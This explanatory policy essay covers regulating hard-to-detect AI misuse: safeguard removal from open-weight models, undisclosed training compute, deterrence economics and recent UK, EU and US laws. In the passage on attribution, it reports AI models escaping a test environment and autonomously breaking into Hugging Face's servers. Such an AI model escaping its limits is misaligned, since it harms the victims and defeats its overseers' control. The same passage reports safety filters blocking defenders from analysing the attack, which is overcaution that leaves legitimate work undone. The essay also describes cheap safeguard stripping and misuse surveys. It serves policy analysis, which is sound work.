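# Regulating AI misuse that is hard to detect: covert fine-tuning of open-weight models and undisclosed compute use

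## Which AI activities leave traces

Policy debates often return to two uses of AI that are hard for authorities to detect. People can download a model and alter it on their own computers, for instance so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Companies or states can also train a large model, or hold a large stock of chips, without telling a regulator. A private alteration leaves almost no trace outside the room where it happens, but a big training project fills buildings, draws power and employs people, so whether anyone notices it depends mostly on who is in a position to look. Anyone deciding on a rule therefore needs to know which activity it is for and what that activity physically involves.

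### Weights, training and inference

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, predicts what should follow the text it is given. Its predictions depend on its weights (also called parameters), which are billions of numbers stored in a file. Training sets those numbers. The developer's computers process a vast body of text in small pieces called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. They compare the model's prediction of each next token with the real one and adjust the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Developers then usually train the model further to hold a conversation and to refuse certain requests, such as help with making weapons. Those refusals and any filters around the model are its safeguards.

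Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small amount of new data to change its behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes, while someone else might do it to stop the model from refusing requests. Safeguard removal means eliminating these refusals, either by fine-tuning or by editing the weights directly. Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. All of these activities use compute, which is the amount of calculation and, by extension, the chips that perform it. Compute is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition.

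### Why nobody can watch or recall a downloaded model

Many AI companies keep their models' weights on their own servers, so they can inspect users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it banned and reported accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic could do so partly because the model ran on a system it oversaw.

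An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Once it is on a user's machine, it needs no internet connection, and no requests reach the developer. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the developer then cannot monitor how people deploy the model, spot patterns of abuse, or trace a given misuse to its source. Their statement carries some weight because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open-weight models itself. Developers can ship filters alongside the weights, but a user who controls the computer can switch them off.

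A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once others have downloaded it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. When outside testers found that an update to the closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because the copies were already on other people's disks. Such copies are easy to keep, since the weights of even the largest open models take up about one terabyte (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*) and fit on an ordinary external drive. Even a holder who deleted every copy could not prove having done so.

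According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), removing a model from a hub (a website that hosts models for download, such as Hugging Face) is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can find a copy that somebody has rehosted or stored.

### How much computing each activity needs

A standard approximation for the compute of a training run is

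C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from counting operations. To process one token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more. Inference needs only the first two. (Many of the largest models use only part of the network for each token, and N then counts the parameters in use.) The formula covers a single run, without the failed attempts and side experiments around it, so a whole project consumes more.

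Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens, about as much text as a hundred novels, takes 6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations per second at the precision usual in training. A real job can reasonably be assumed to reach 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14 operations per second. At that rate, the fine-tuning takes 10,500 seconds, or just under three hours, of one chip's computing time.

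In practice, one chip doesn't have enough memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, but the weights alone take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Full fine-tuning also stores corrections and running averages for every weight, which pushes the total past a terabyte. The person therefore has to spread the work over a dozen or more chips for a correspondingly shorter time, or over fewer chips if they adjust only a small part of the model, but either way the work takes very few chip-hours.

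Some laws begin to impose duties when a run reaches 10^26 FLOP. At the same 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days, so finishing a run of that size in that time takes about 29,000 of them. Each draws up to 700 watts, or roughly double that with its share of servers, networking and cooling. The site therefore needs close to 40 megawatts, around the average draw of 30,000 American homes, for more than three months.

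The large run uses about 24 million times as much compute as the fine-tuning run, so no plausible reporting threshold could cover both. If a chip-hour costs $2, the large run costs about $140 million and the fine-tuning run about $6.

Inference takes even less compute. A thousand-token answer from the 70-billion-parameter model takes 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP. One H100 could do that arithmetic in less than half a second at the same utilisation, but reading the weights from memory stretches the real time to tens of seconds. According to Barnett, a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

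Removing safeguards can also be very cheap. Casper and colleagues note that even models built to resist thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning might fall to an attack that takes minutes and costs tens of dollars. However, Tse and colleagues point out that serving and fine-tuning the very largest open-weight models still takes substantial compute and expertise, so the risk from those models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. These requirements do little to help detection, because a few servers do not stand out among the millions in the world's data centres.

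### What each activity leaves behind

The table sets out the traces and the people or organisations who might come across them.

| Activity | Chips and power | Bills and staff | Files and outputs | Who could see traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale training | Tens of thousands of chips; tens of megawatts for months | Chip orders or a cloud bill above $100 million; specialist researchers and engineers | A released model or a new service, if the developer goes public | Chip makers and sellers, power companies, cloud providers, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers |
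| Fine-tuning | From one chip to a few dozen, for minutes or hours | A small cloud bill, or none on owned hardware; one person is enough | A derivative model, if its maker publishes it | A cloud provider (the rental, usually not its purpose); a model hub |
| Safeguard removal | One computer for smaller models; a few servers for the largest | Often none | An altered model, if its maker publishes it; answers the original would have refused | A model hub; whoever receives the outputs |
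| Private inference | A laptop for small models, a few data-centre chips for large ones | A hardware purchase or a small rental | Only the outputs that the user sends or posts | Recipients, victims, online platforms; internet scanners, if the machine is reachable |

Most of the traces in the top row arise whether or not the developer wants publicity. In the other three rows, the most useful traces appear only when somebody publishes a file or uses an output on someone else. A person who alters a model at home and keeps it there may leave no trace except a few kilowatt-hours on an electricity bill.

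Large training runs leave several independent kinds of evidence, which differ in reliability. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Covert sites may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at splitting a training run across several locations, whereas the supply chain for AI chips is narrow. Barnett adds that only a handful of factories produce nearly all high-end AI chips. Smuggled chips weaken this method because they may not appear in any of the sales and financial records that investigators would search. People are another source of evidence. According to Barnett, the researchers able to advance the frontier form a fairly small group, and a government that recruited many of them into a secret programme would struggle to hide their disappearance. Scher and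 Thiergart also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work for a wide range of claims.

Which activities leave traces will change, because better training methods keep reducing the compute that a given level of capability requires. Barnett cites estimates of this reduction that range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year. A capability that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 3,200 in two years at the low end and eight at the high end. That range is too wide to plan around, but at either rate, training a model that today leaves the traces in the top row will eventually leave as few as fine-tuning does now.

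### Three problems behind the word "undetectable"

Officials and researchers use "undetectable" for situations that call for different responses.

Sometimes nobody observes the misuse. Private fine-tuning and offline inference are the standard examples, and an undeclared data centre is another until it is discovered. The remedy, if there is one, is to monitor the places where traces appear, which are model hubs, cloud providers and chip sellers. When the whole activity takes place on one privately owned computer, monitoring would mean searching private computers.

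In other cases, investigators can see what happened but not who was responsible. In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into the servers of Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an unusually detailed record of more than 17,000 logged events, which the company used to reconstruct the timeline and identify the credentials the intruder had touched. Yet the company could not tell which model had driven the attack, or even whether it was a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one. According to WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), an Associated Press report, Hugging Face learned only the following week that the attack came from OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from a test environment. Because these were closed models, OpenAI could examine its own systems and come forward.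 If a criminal had run an open-weight model on private hardware, no developer would have held any records of the attack, and Hugging Face would have had to rely on ordinary forensic work.

The same incident also shows the remaining problem, which is that investigators can see an act and may know who did it but cannot prove its purpose. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked them because a request full of real attack commands looks the same from a defender as from an attacker. They completed the analysis with an open-weight model on their own machines. Altered models constantly raise the same difficulty. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR, quotes specialists who see legitimate uses for models without guardrails in cybersecurity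 research and in police simulations of terrorist attacks. Possessing such a model is therefore weak evidence of intent.

An inspector at a declared data centre may not know whether it is training a prohibited model or answering customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart judge that the two are likely to be difficult to distinguish using outside measurements, such as power consumption, when the operator is a well-resourced state trying to deceive inspectors.

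More monitoring helps detect hidden acts and sometimes helps identify who carried them out, but it does much less to establish their purpose. Legislators therefore have to choose what prosecutors must prove. An offence that requires harmful intent will be hard to prove, while one that covers the act of altering a model is easier to prove but also applies to security researchers.

### How often people misuse open-weight models

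Nobody has a reliable figure for how common AI misuse is. Bengio and colleagues say that the use of AI-generated content in crime generally is well documented, but that systematic data on its prevalence and severity remain limited. Data on the misuse of open-weight models are scarcer still, because the developers have no logs from which to count cases.

Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to both Casper and colleagues and a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The evidence is strongest for images, probably because offenders share them and investigators can then find them. Someone who acts on advice from a text model never has to show the conversation to anyone.

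*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) examines discussions of video models on Reddit. For Wan2.x, a family of open-weight models, the sample had 1.39 discussions of sexual content for every discussion of other content. The ratio was 1.04 for Stable Video Diffusion, also open-weight, and 0.58 for Grok, a closed system that still accounted for 12.7% of all the sexual discussions. These figures suggest where interest lies, but they do not measure abuse, because much discussion of sexual content involves no harm to anyone, and people who make images of real victims have reasons not to discuss it on a public forum.

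Two larger surveys counted software. The first, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), identified 1,643 public applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that build on models without safeguards. It classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or malware, and the rest as ambiguous. The survey does not show how many people ran these applications or what happened when they did. The search relied on keywords and model names, so it would tend to find projects that advertise their lack of restrictions, and it would miss private code.

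The cybersecurity companies SentinelOne and Censys came closer to observing actual use. They spent 293 days examining open-weight models running on machines that anyone could reach over the internet, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax, *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026). In about a quarter of cases they could read the system prompt, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave, and they judged that 7.5% of those prompts could enable harmful activity. That is roughly 2% of all cases, but the prompts in the other three quarters were unreadable. A careful offender would not leave the machine open to scanning, so the figure is little help in estimating whether misuse is more or less common in private use.

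The remaining evidence is anecdotal. NPR's report mentions X users who say they made pornography with altered models, a participant in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack, and a cybercrime forum user who recommended a safeguard-removal tool to someone who wanted to make scam calls. These are people's own statements, and boasting is common in such places, but they show that some people with bad intentions know about altered models and want them.

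The public record is also skewed towards closed models, because their providers can detect misuse and announce it, as Anthropic did. No one can do the same for a model running offline. We should therefore expect few confirmed cases of open-weight misuse whether it is rare or common.

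## Working out whether a rule would deter

Economists analyse law enforcement by assuming that people weigh what they would gain from an offence against what they might lose. The assumption is crude, but it lets a legislator check with simple arithmetic whether a proposed penalty could work at all.

### The basic model

The approach goes back to Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*. Gary Becker, an American economist, assumed that a person commits an offence when it promises more than other uses of the same time and resources. In its simplest form, the threat of punishment deters someone when

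p × F > g

where p is the probability of punishment, F is the penalty in money and g is the gain from the offence. A prison term enters F as the earnings and freedom that the offender would lose, converted into money. The formula also treats people as neutral towards risk, so that a one-in-ten chance of losing €100 counts the same as a certain loss of €10.

Suppose a company with an annual turnover of €1 billion would save €3 million by not reporting a training run. If the law caps fines at 3% of turnover, as EU law does for large developers of general-purpose AI models, the company can be fined at most €30 million. That fine would deter the company only if p exceeds 10%. If not reporting the run were instead worth €30 million, perhaps because it hid a project from competitors, even certain punishment would not outweigh the gain.

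In the other example, a person who owns €50,000 could make €10,000 by illegally altering a model. However large the statutory fine is, the state can collect at most €50,000, so a fine deters this person only if p, the probability of being fined, exceeds 20%. If the person does all the work on a home computer, p may be closer to 0.1%, which would make the expected fine about €50.

In both cases p is the chance of punishment, which is lower than the chance of detection. *Deterrence*, by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, describes it as the product of the chances at several stages, such as apprehension and then conviction. Suppose a regulator discovers a quarter of all unreported training runs and can prove half of those cases. Then p is 12.5%, which looks high enough to deter the company above. But if courts on average impose half the maximum fine, the expected penalty is 12.5% of €15 million,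 or about €1.9 million, and concealment is profitable again.

Inspection errors weaken deterrence further, and any technical test for altered models will both miss some offenders and accuse some innocent parties. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows how to account for both errors. If inspectors examine a share p of all parties, miss a share q₀ of the offenders they examine and wrongly accuse a share q₁ of the innocent, the effective probability falls from p to p × (1 − q₀ − q₁). False accusations reduce deterrence as much as missed offenders do, because someone who may be penalized anyway has less reason to obey. For example, if inspectors examine half of all parties, miss 20% of offenders and accuse 10% of the innocent, the effective probability is 35%.

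### Why a bigger penalty cannot replace detection

Raising p takes investigators, judges and equipment, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. Becker therefore concluded that if offenders care only about the product of p and F, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few very heavily. This may tempt legislators who face an activity that is nearly impossible to detect.

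Very high fines work poorly against offenders who cannot pay them. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the best penalty is also the highest possible one, but it is limited to the offender's wealth. Prison can punish beyond that limit, though it costs the public money and harms the prisoner, and it still does not make the policy workable when the chance of punishment is tiny. If that chance is one in a thousand, deterring someone who stands to gain €10,000 takes a penalty as bad for them as losing €10 million. A prison term that long would be far out of proportion to the offence.

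Real offenders also respond differently to the likelihood and the severity of punishment. Nagin singles out five studies of imprisonment as convincing, and the threat of prison had a substantial effect in only one of them. In that study, a randomised trial with people who owed court-ordered fines, the threat of imminent and highly certain jail time, even a short stay, was a powerful incentive to pay. California's "three strikes" law had a moderate effect. People with two convictions for serious felonies face 25 years or more for a third, and their arrest rates were about 20% lower than those of a comparable group with one such conviction. The extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the prevented crimes would have.

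The remaining three studies found no clear deterrent effect. Much longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect on homicide. Offending in Florida did not drop measurably at age 18, when the harsher adult courts take over. In a national survey, young men rated their risk of jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher once they reached adulthood, but there was no convincing sign that they committed fewer crimes.

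Nagin concludes that lengthening an already long sentence deters little, if at all, and that the certainty of apprehension matters more than the severity of the punishment. One explanation is that people can lose their job, friends and reputation from an arrest alone. Another is that criminals know little about the penalties for specific crimes, as the US National Institute of Justice points out. Becker had earlier explained the same pattern by supposing that offenders enjoy risk.

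Most of this research concerns ordinary crime by individuals. A large AI company has lawyers who know the maximum fine, and it may well respond to an increase. The research is therefore stronger evidence against harsh sentences for private misuse than against large fines for companies. But even a large fine amounts to a very small expected penalty if the company has almost no chance of being caught.

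Extreme penalties can also lower p. A juror who is fairly sure of a defendant's guilt may convict if the penalty is a fine but hesitate if it is twenty years in prison. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods above a modest value could carry the death penalty, so juries often valued the goods just below that threshold. Judges also face formal limits, since the US Constitution forbids excessive fines and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids penalties disproportionate to the offence. A ruinous sentence for altering a model at home would look especially arbitrary if thousands of others had done the same undetected.

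### Punishing the act or the harm

Governments also choose when to step in. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) classifies enforcement methods by the type of sanction, when enforcement happens, and who enforces. An authority can physically prevent an act, punish it whether or not it does damage, or punish it only if it does damage.

*Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) gives an example of why it matters whether the law punishes an act or only the harm it causes. An act brings a person a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000, so the expected harm is 100 and society would be better off preventing it. If the law punishes only actual harm, the person faces a 10% chance of paying and needs assets of at least 500 for the threat to deter them. If the law always punishes the act itself, assets of 50 are enough. Punishing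 the act can therefore deter people and companies too poor to pay for the harm they might do.

The example assumes that the authority always sees the act, which is exactly what fails for private fine-tuning. If inspectors detected only 1% of such acts, the person would need assets of 5,000 before an act-based penalty worked, ten times as much as under the harm-based rule (assuming that investigators can always trace the harm). Punishing the act needs the smaller penalty only when

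chance of detecting the act > chance that it causes harm × chance of tracing that harm

A large unreported training run probably passes this test, because chips, power bills and employees can reveal it before anyone is harmed. A model altered at home often fails it, because victims may complain about fraud or sexual imagery made with the model, but nobody has a reason to complain about the alteration itself.

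Another drawback of act-based rules is that they catch people who harm nobody. In a simple model with risk-neutral offenders, Garoupa and Obidzinski, in *The Scope of Punishment*, find that punishing acts deters as well as punishing harm but means punishing more people. Shavell guesses that courts would face at least a thousand times as many cases if they had to judge all dangerous everyday behaviour, not only the accidents it causes. They would also have to decide which behaviour was dangerous, which is harder before any harm has occurred.

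Regulators cannot rely on penalties after the event to deter catastrophic harm. Suppose a company with assets of €2 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing €100 billion of damage. The expected damage is €100 million, but the company can lose only its €2 billion, so its own expected loss is €2 million. It would refuse to spend €5 million on a precaution that removed the whole risk. Shavell gives this gap between possible harm and available assets as a main reason why governments regulate nuclear plants and fire safety in advance. If the culprit is hard to trace, the expected penalty is even lower. Penalties after the event also do not deter an attacker who expects to die in the attack.

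Where punishment is this weak, prevention becomes more attractive. Shavell suggests fencing a reservoir if its polluters are hard to catch. Private fine-tuning has no obvious equivalent of a fence once the weights are public, so a preventive rule has to apply to the developer before release or to something else the attacker needs. Shavell also notes that safety regulators favour requirements that are easy to check. For example, they require sprinklers in a hotel but rarely limit how much wood it may store in the basement. A duty to report a training run would similarly be easier to check than a duty to use a model responsibly.

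### Lower penalties for those who report themselves

An authority that struggles to find offenders can pay some of them, in effect, to come forward. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, an offender who confesses pays a reduced penalty r, while one who stays silent faces the full penalty F with probability p. The offender reports if

r ≤ p × F

The company in the first example faces a fine of €30 million. At p = 10%, it would report a breach if reporting cost it no more than €3 million. Setting r at exactly €3 million doesn't change the company's incentive to break the rule, because it expects to lose that much either way, but the regulator no longer has to detect the breach. Early reports can also limit the damage, as when a factory reports a toxic spill while others can still contain it.

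The discount has to grow as detection gets worse. At p = 2%, the company comes forward only if its penalty is cut by at least 98%, to €600,000 or less. That is close to an amnesty, since a company that saved €3 million by breaking the rule could confess and still be at least €2.4 million ahead. Self-reporting makes enforcement cheaper when companies already face a credible threat of punishment, but it cannot create that threat.

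Confessions don't always save the authority money. It has to pay to handle every one, whereas without them it would deal only with the offenders it caught. By Kaplow and Shavell's formula, when the chance of being caught is 2% (p = 2%), the scheme saves money only if examining a suspect costs more than 49 times as much as processing a report and collecting the payment.

Kaplow and Shavell think governments often reduce penalties too little for offenders who confess, even where the chance of punishment is well below 100%. They add that some offenders stay silent because they underestimate the risk, some because they know detection is unlikely, and some because they don't realise they have broken a rule. Their example of the last is a firm that doesn't know a chemical it uses is on a list of toxic substances. A company that has miscounted the compute in a training run would be in the same position,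 and no discount would lead it to confess.

### Whom p and F can move

Nagin calls people who pay attention to the threat of punishment "deterrables", according to excerpts from his work quoted on the blog Exploring the Problem Space (2022). The people an AI rule would cover differ greatly in how much attention they pay to that threat.

Deterrence works best on careful firms. They employ people to read new laws, and a public finding against them could drive away customers and investors on top of the fine. A moderate penalty with a believable chance of discovery is usually enough to make them comply, and many would comply with less. The greater danger is that a vague rule could lead them to give up lawful work to avoid breaking it.

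A careless firm has never done the calculation. Its engineers may not know that a reporting duty exists, so doubling the penalty F has no effect until someone tells them. Inspections, published cases and reminders from suppliers work better because they make the firm think discovery is more likely. Simple requirements also help. Once such a firm starts considering the rules, it responds much as a careful one does.

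Determined criminals are much harder to deter. Somebody planning a large fraud or a terrorist attack already risks a long sentence, and Nagin finds that extra severity deters least when sentences are already long, so a few more years for removing a model's safeguards would add little. Experienced offenders also rate their risk of punishment lower than novices do, and avoiding arrest lowers their estimate further. Raising the chance of being caught could affect them, but the authorities have few ways to do that for work done on a private computer. The law may still deter less committed people, such as a curious user who could lose a career.

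Foreign states are largely outside the model. No domestic court can make a foreign government pay a penalty, and that government may be seeking a military advantage that it would not trade for any plausible sum. The risk of detection can still influence a state, because other governments that discover a secret programme can respond with trade restrictions, diplomatic pressure or programmes of their own. A company that hides a project on its own government's orders is also largely outside the model, because the authority that would prosecute it wants the project hidden.

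### Questions to put to a proposed rule

The model suggests four questions for anyone drafting a rule or judging an existing one.

1. Who can see the breach? The answer should name a person or organisation and say what would come to their notice, such as an order for chips or a file on a public website. If the offender is the only witness, p is close to zero and no realistic penalty will make up for it.

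2. Who can prove it? A regulator can show from its own files that a company submitted no report, although it must also show that the company had to submit one. Proving why somebody altered a model is much harder. Where the proof depends on a technical test, the drafter needs to know how often it misses offenders and how often it accuses the innocent.

3. Who would be deterred? It helps to put rough figures for p, F and g into the formula for each kind of party separately. A rule that moves only careful firms may still be worthwhile if their mistakes are the main danger. If the danger comes from criminals, the same rule mostly produces paperwork.

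4. What does compliance cost everyone else? Becker deliberately asked how many offences society should permit, because beyond some point preventing another one costs more than it is worth. Suppose a rule makes 100,000 lawful developers spend €500 a year each and deters 20 people who would otherwise have caused harm. Each of those 20 costs €50 million ÷ 20 = €2.5 million to deter, before counting the work of the regulator or any useful research that people abandon. That is a bargain if one of them would have started an epidemic, and very poor value if they would all have written spam.

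## Banning private modification, possession and safeguard-removal tools

Lawmakers in Britain, the European Union and the United States have passed or drafted several rules that could apply to what people do with AI on their own computers. Most of them concern sexual imagery. They differ a good deal in which acts they cover, and for private conduct the acts covered matter more than the size of the penalty.

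### What the current measures cover

The widest offence is in section 72 of Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer a "thing" for creating sexual abuse images of children. The term covers programs, services and electronic information, so it includes a file of model weights. Someone who fine-tunes an image model for this purpose at home and never shows it to anybody would commit the offence by adapting the model, and again by keeping it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A person has a defence if they received the tool unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they had no cause to suspect what it was. In late August 2026, the official text of the Act marked the section as not yet in force.

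Another British offence covers nudification tools, which make fake intimate images. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has been in force since 29 June 2026 and carries up to three years in prison. It applies to people who make, adapt, supply or offer such a tool, but not to people who merely possess one. A reasonable person must consider that they did so for that use, and anyone who took all reasonable steps to prevent images without consent has a defence. The law probably treats possession of these tools differently from possession of child abuse image generators because adults can consent to intimate images of themselves, whereas nobody can lawfully use a child abuse image generator.

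The EU has added two bans to its AI Act that apply from 2 December 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados, they prohibit placing on the market, putting into service or using AI systems that create non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. Breaches fall in the Act's highest penalty tier, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The maximum is the higher figure for large companies and the lower for small ones, so a small firm with a turnover of €1 million could be fined at most €70,000.

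How the EU bans apply to private individuals is less clear. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 exempts people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity from the duties it places on users, so someone who only runs a nudification program at home probably falls outside the ban. It is harder to say whether the ban covers someone who builds one, because the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use.

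In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced the SAFE AI Act in July 2026 to prohibit software designed to circumvent certain AI safeguards. The U.S. Senate's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) covers only controls that stop a publicly released image or video model from generating child pornography, which it calls "technical controls". It would not prohibit a tool that makes a text model answer questions about weapons. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) described the bill more broadly, as prohibiting software designed to circumvent AI safety controls.

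Even for image models, the bill would not restrict private conduct, including possessing or using a tool to defeat such a control. It would forbid people to deliberately manufacture, import or offer to the public a tool that they design and promote for that purpose, or that they knowingly market for it. The bill contains no criminal penalty. Instead, victims and developers whose controls were subverted could sue for statutory damages of $50,000, and up to three times as much for a repeat violation within three years. One clause also lets victims sue anyone who generates abuse images of them "in violation of" the tool ban, but that ban does not cover generating images, so a committee would need to fix the clause. The bill was still a proposal in November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), and like every pending bill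 it lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act in January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a popular open-weight model. The bill, which has not become law, would ban imports of AI technology developed in China. It would apply the criminal penalties of US export law, which for wilful violations are up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Commentators pointed out that downloading DeepSeek's weights could count as importing them. On that reading, a student who knowingly broke the ban to try the model on a laptop would risk those penalties.

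The table compares the acts that each measure would reach.

| Measure | Altering a model at home | Keeping the altered model | Offering a model or tool to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, child abuse image generators | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UK, fake intimate image generators | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU bans | Unclear | No | Yes, in the course of business |
| SAFE AI Act (bill) | No, unless the person makes and promotes a removal tool | No | Removal tools for image and video models only |
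| Hawley bill | No, but the download itself may be an illegal import | No | Imports from China |

None of the measures makes it an offence to remove a text model's safeguards as such.

### What a rarely enforced ban can still do

The previous section's arithmetic implies that a ban on conduct police almost never detect will deter very few people. Supporters can accept this and still want the law, because it has effects that do not depend on detection.

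These bans have their most concrete effect when police already have the computer. Officers in England and Wales arrest about 1,000 people a month for online child sexual offences, according to UA.News' *Britain bans possession of some extreme pornography*, which summarises a report in The Guardian. When they search those people's devices, they may find an image model that somebody has trained on abuse material. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that making or keeping the images was already illegal but that the fine-tuned models were not. This gap matters because someone with a working generator can make new images at any time and delete them afterwards instead of storing them.

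The factsheet also mentions an anonymous web page with links to models that could reproduce the likenesses of 128 named victims. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks abuse imagery, found the page. Possessing one of those models seems serious enough to justify a separate charge.

A conviction for the new offence lets a court deal with the tool itself, and a prison sentence of a year or more for the offence puts the person on the sex offenders' register. Opponents can object that most such suspects will face charges over images anyway, so the offence mainly lengthens their sentences, and longer sentences deter little. They are probably right about deterrence, but the other consequences are useful even if nobody else hears of the case.

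A ban also gives platforms a reason to remove files. Under section 72, a company that stores a user's file commits no offence as long as it does not know the file is an abuse-image generator. Once it knows, it has to remove the file promptly to keep that protection. A charity or a police officer can therefore notify a model hub about such a file and expect the hub to remove it.

Without such a law, the platform decides whether to host these tools. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a reprinted Financial Times investigation, describes a safeguard-removal tool that anyone can get from GitHub. Its creator claims that people have used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which have been downloaded 13 million times in total. GitHub told the newspaper that it prohibits content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows source code that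 could be used to develop malware, because such code has educational value. That policy is defensible, but a legislature that disagrees can override it with a law that can be enforced without searching people's homes.

Supporters' most ambitious claim is that a law changes what people think is acceptable. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, made the argument in *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996). A standard example is the rule that owners must clean up after their dogs. Police hardly ever enforce it, yet many people comply, partly because the law gives their neighbours the confidence to complain. Richard McAdams, in *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015), explains how this could work without the threat of punishment. People learn from a law what others disapprove of, and most want to avoid disapproval. A law also helps people coordinate, as when a smoking ban settles whether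 the smoker or the non-smoker in a bar should give way.

McAdams's mechanism should work poorly on purely private use, though, because a person altering a model at home has no bystanders, unlike a dog owner or a smoker. It has a better chance with people who publish altered models, since they have an audience and often seem to enjoy it, and with the engineers and moderators who decide what a hub will host. Sunstein himself held that support for a law on expressive grounds should rest on plausible judgments about its effect on norms, not just on the value of the statement. The norm against child abuse imagery is already about as strong as a norm can be, so the law can add little to it. There is no settled norm on removing a text model's refusals, and a ban might help create one or might just seem silly to many programmers.

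### What it costs

If the 13 million downloads came from a million people, and a country made possession of such models a crime and prosecuted a hundred of those people a year, each person's annual risk of prosecution would be one in ten thousand. Those prosecuted would mostly be people the police had met for some other reason, plus a few who had boasted online, rather than a random sample or the most dangerous users. The law would give prosecutors considerable power over anyone they already disliked, and an extra charge they could use to press defendants into pleading guilty to something else.

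British police have had to enforce a law of this kind since 6 November 2026, when it became an offence to possess certain extreme pornographic images, including realistic AI-generated ones. The ban covers files on a person's own phone or computer, even those obtained before that date, according to the law firm PCB Byrne's guide, *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026). UA.News reported that a detective at West Mercia Police said monitoring compliance would be difficult, and that the head of her unit said officers must concentrate on distributors. If they do, the possession offence will mostly catch people who have come to police attention for something else. A legislature could make enforcement less arbitrary by publishing charging guidelines, or by making possession an offence only alongside another crime. It could also leave possession out of the offence, as Parliament did for nudification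 tools.

Searches are a more serious worry. The same British Act lets border officers require travellers to unlock their devices if the officers reasonably suspect them of holding child abuse material. A scan then compares the contents with a police database of known images in about 15 seconds. Refusing without reasonable cause is an offence and leads to seizure of the device and a full forensic download. The government reports in its factsheet that in trials 70% of 44 devices examined with their owners' consent produced actionable intelligence, and that a third of this, from around ten devices, was relevant to child protection. It does not explain how officers chose the travellers, so the rate may be far higher than among people in general.

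The scan recognises only files already in the database, so it would miss a newly fine-tuned model just as it misses new photographs. Enforcing a ban on altered models directly would require the full forensic download for many more people, and an ordinary altered text model differs from a lawful one only in the values of some of its weights. Supporters reply that a possession offence does not by itself authorise any searches. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, made a similar point about the pornography ban when she objected to claims that it lets the authorities monitor personal phones. She is right, but police generally need to suspect a crime before they can get a warrant, and each new possession offence gives them another crime to suspect.

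Bans also burden security researchers, who have to try removing a model's safeguards to learn whether they resist tampering, and who may need to possess an abuse-image generator to study one. The British Act deals with this partly through defences for crime prevention and for government bodies, and partly by letting a minister permit selected organisations to hold such tools for testing. A large laboratory can apply for permission, but a doctoral student who finds a problem by accident may have to rely on a defence, which means proving it after being charged.

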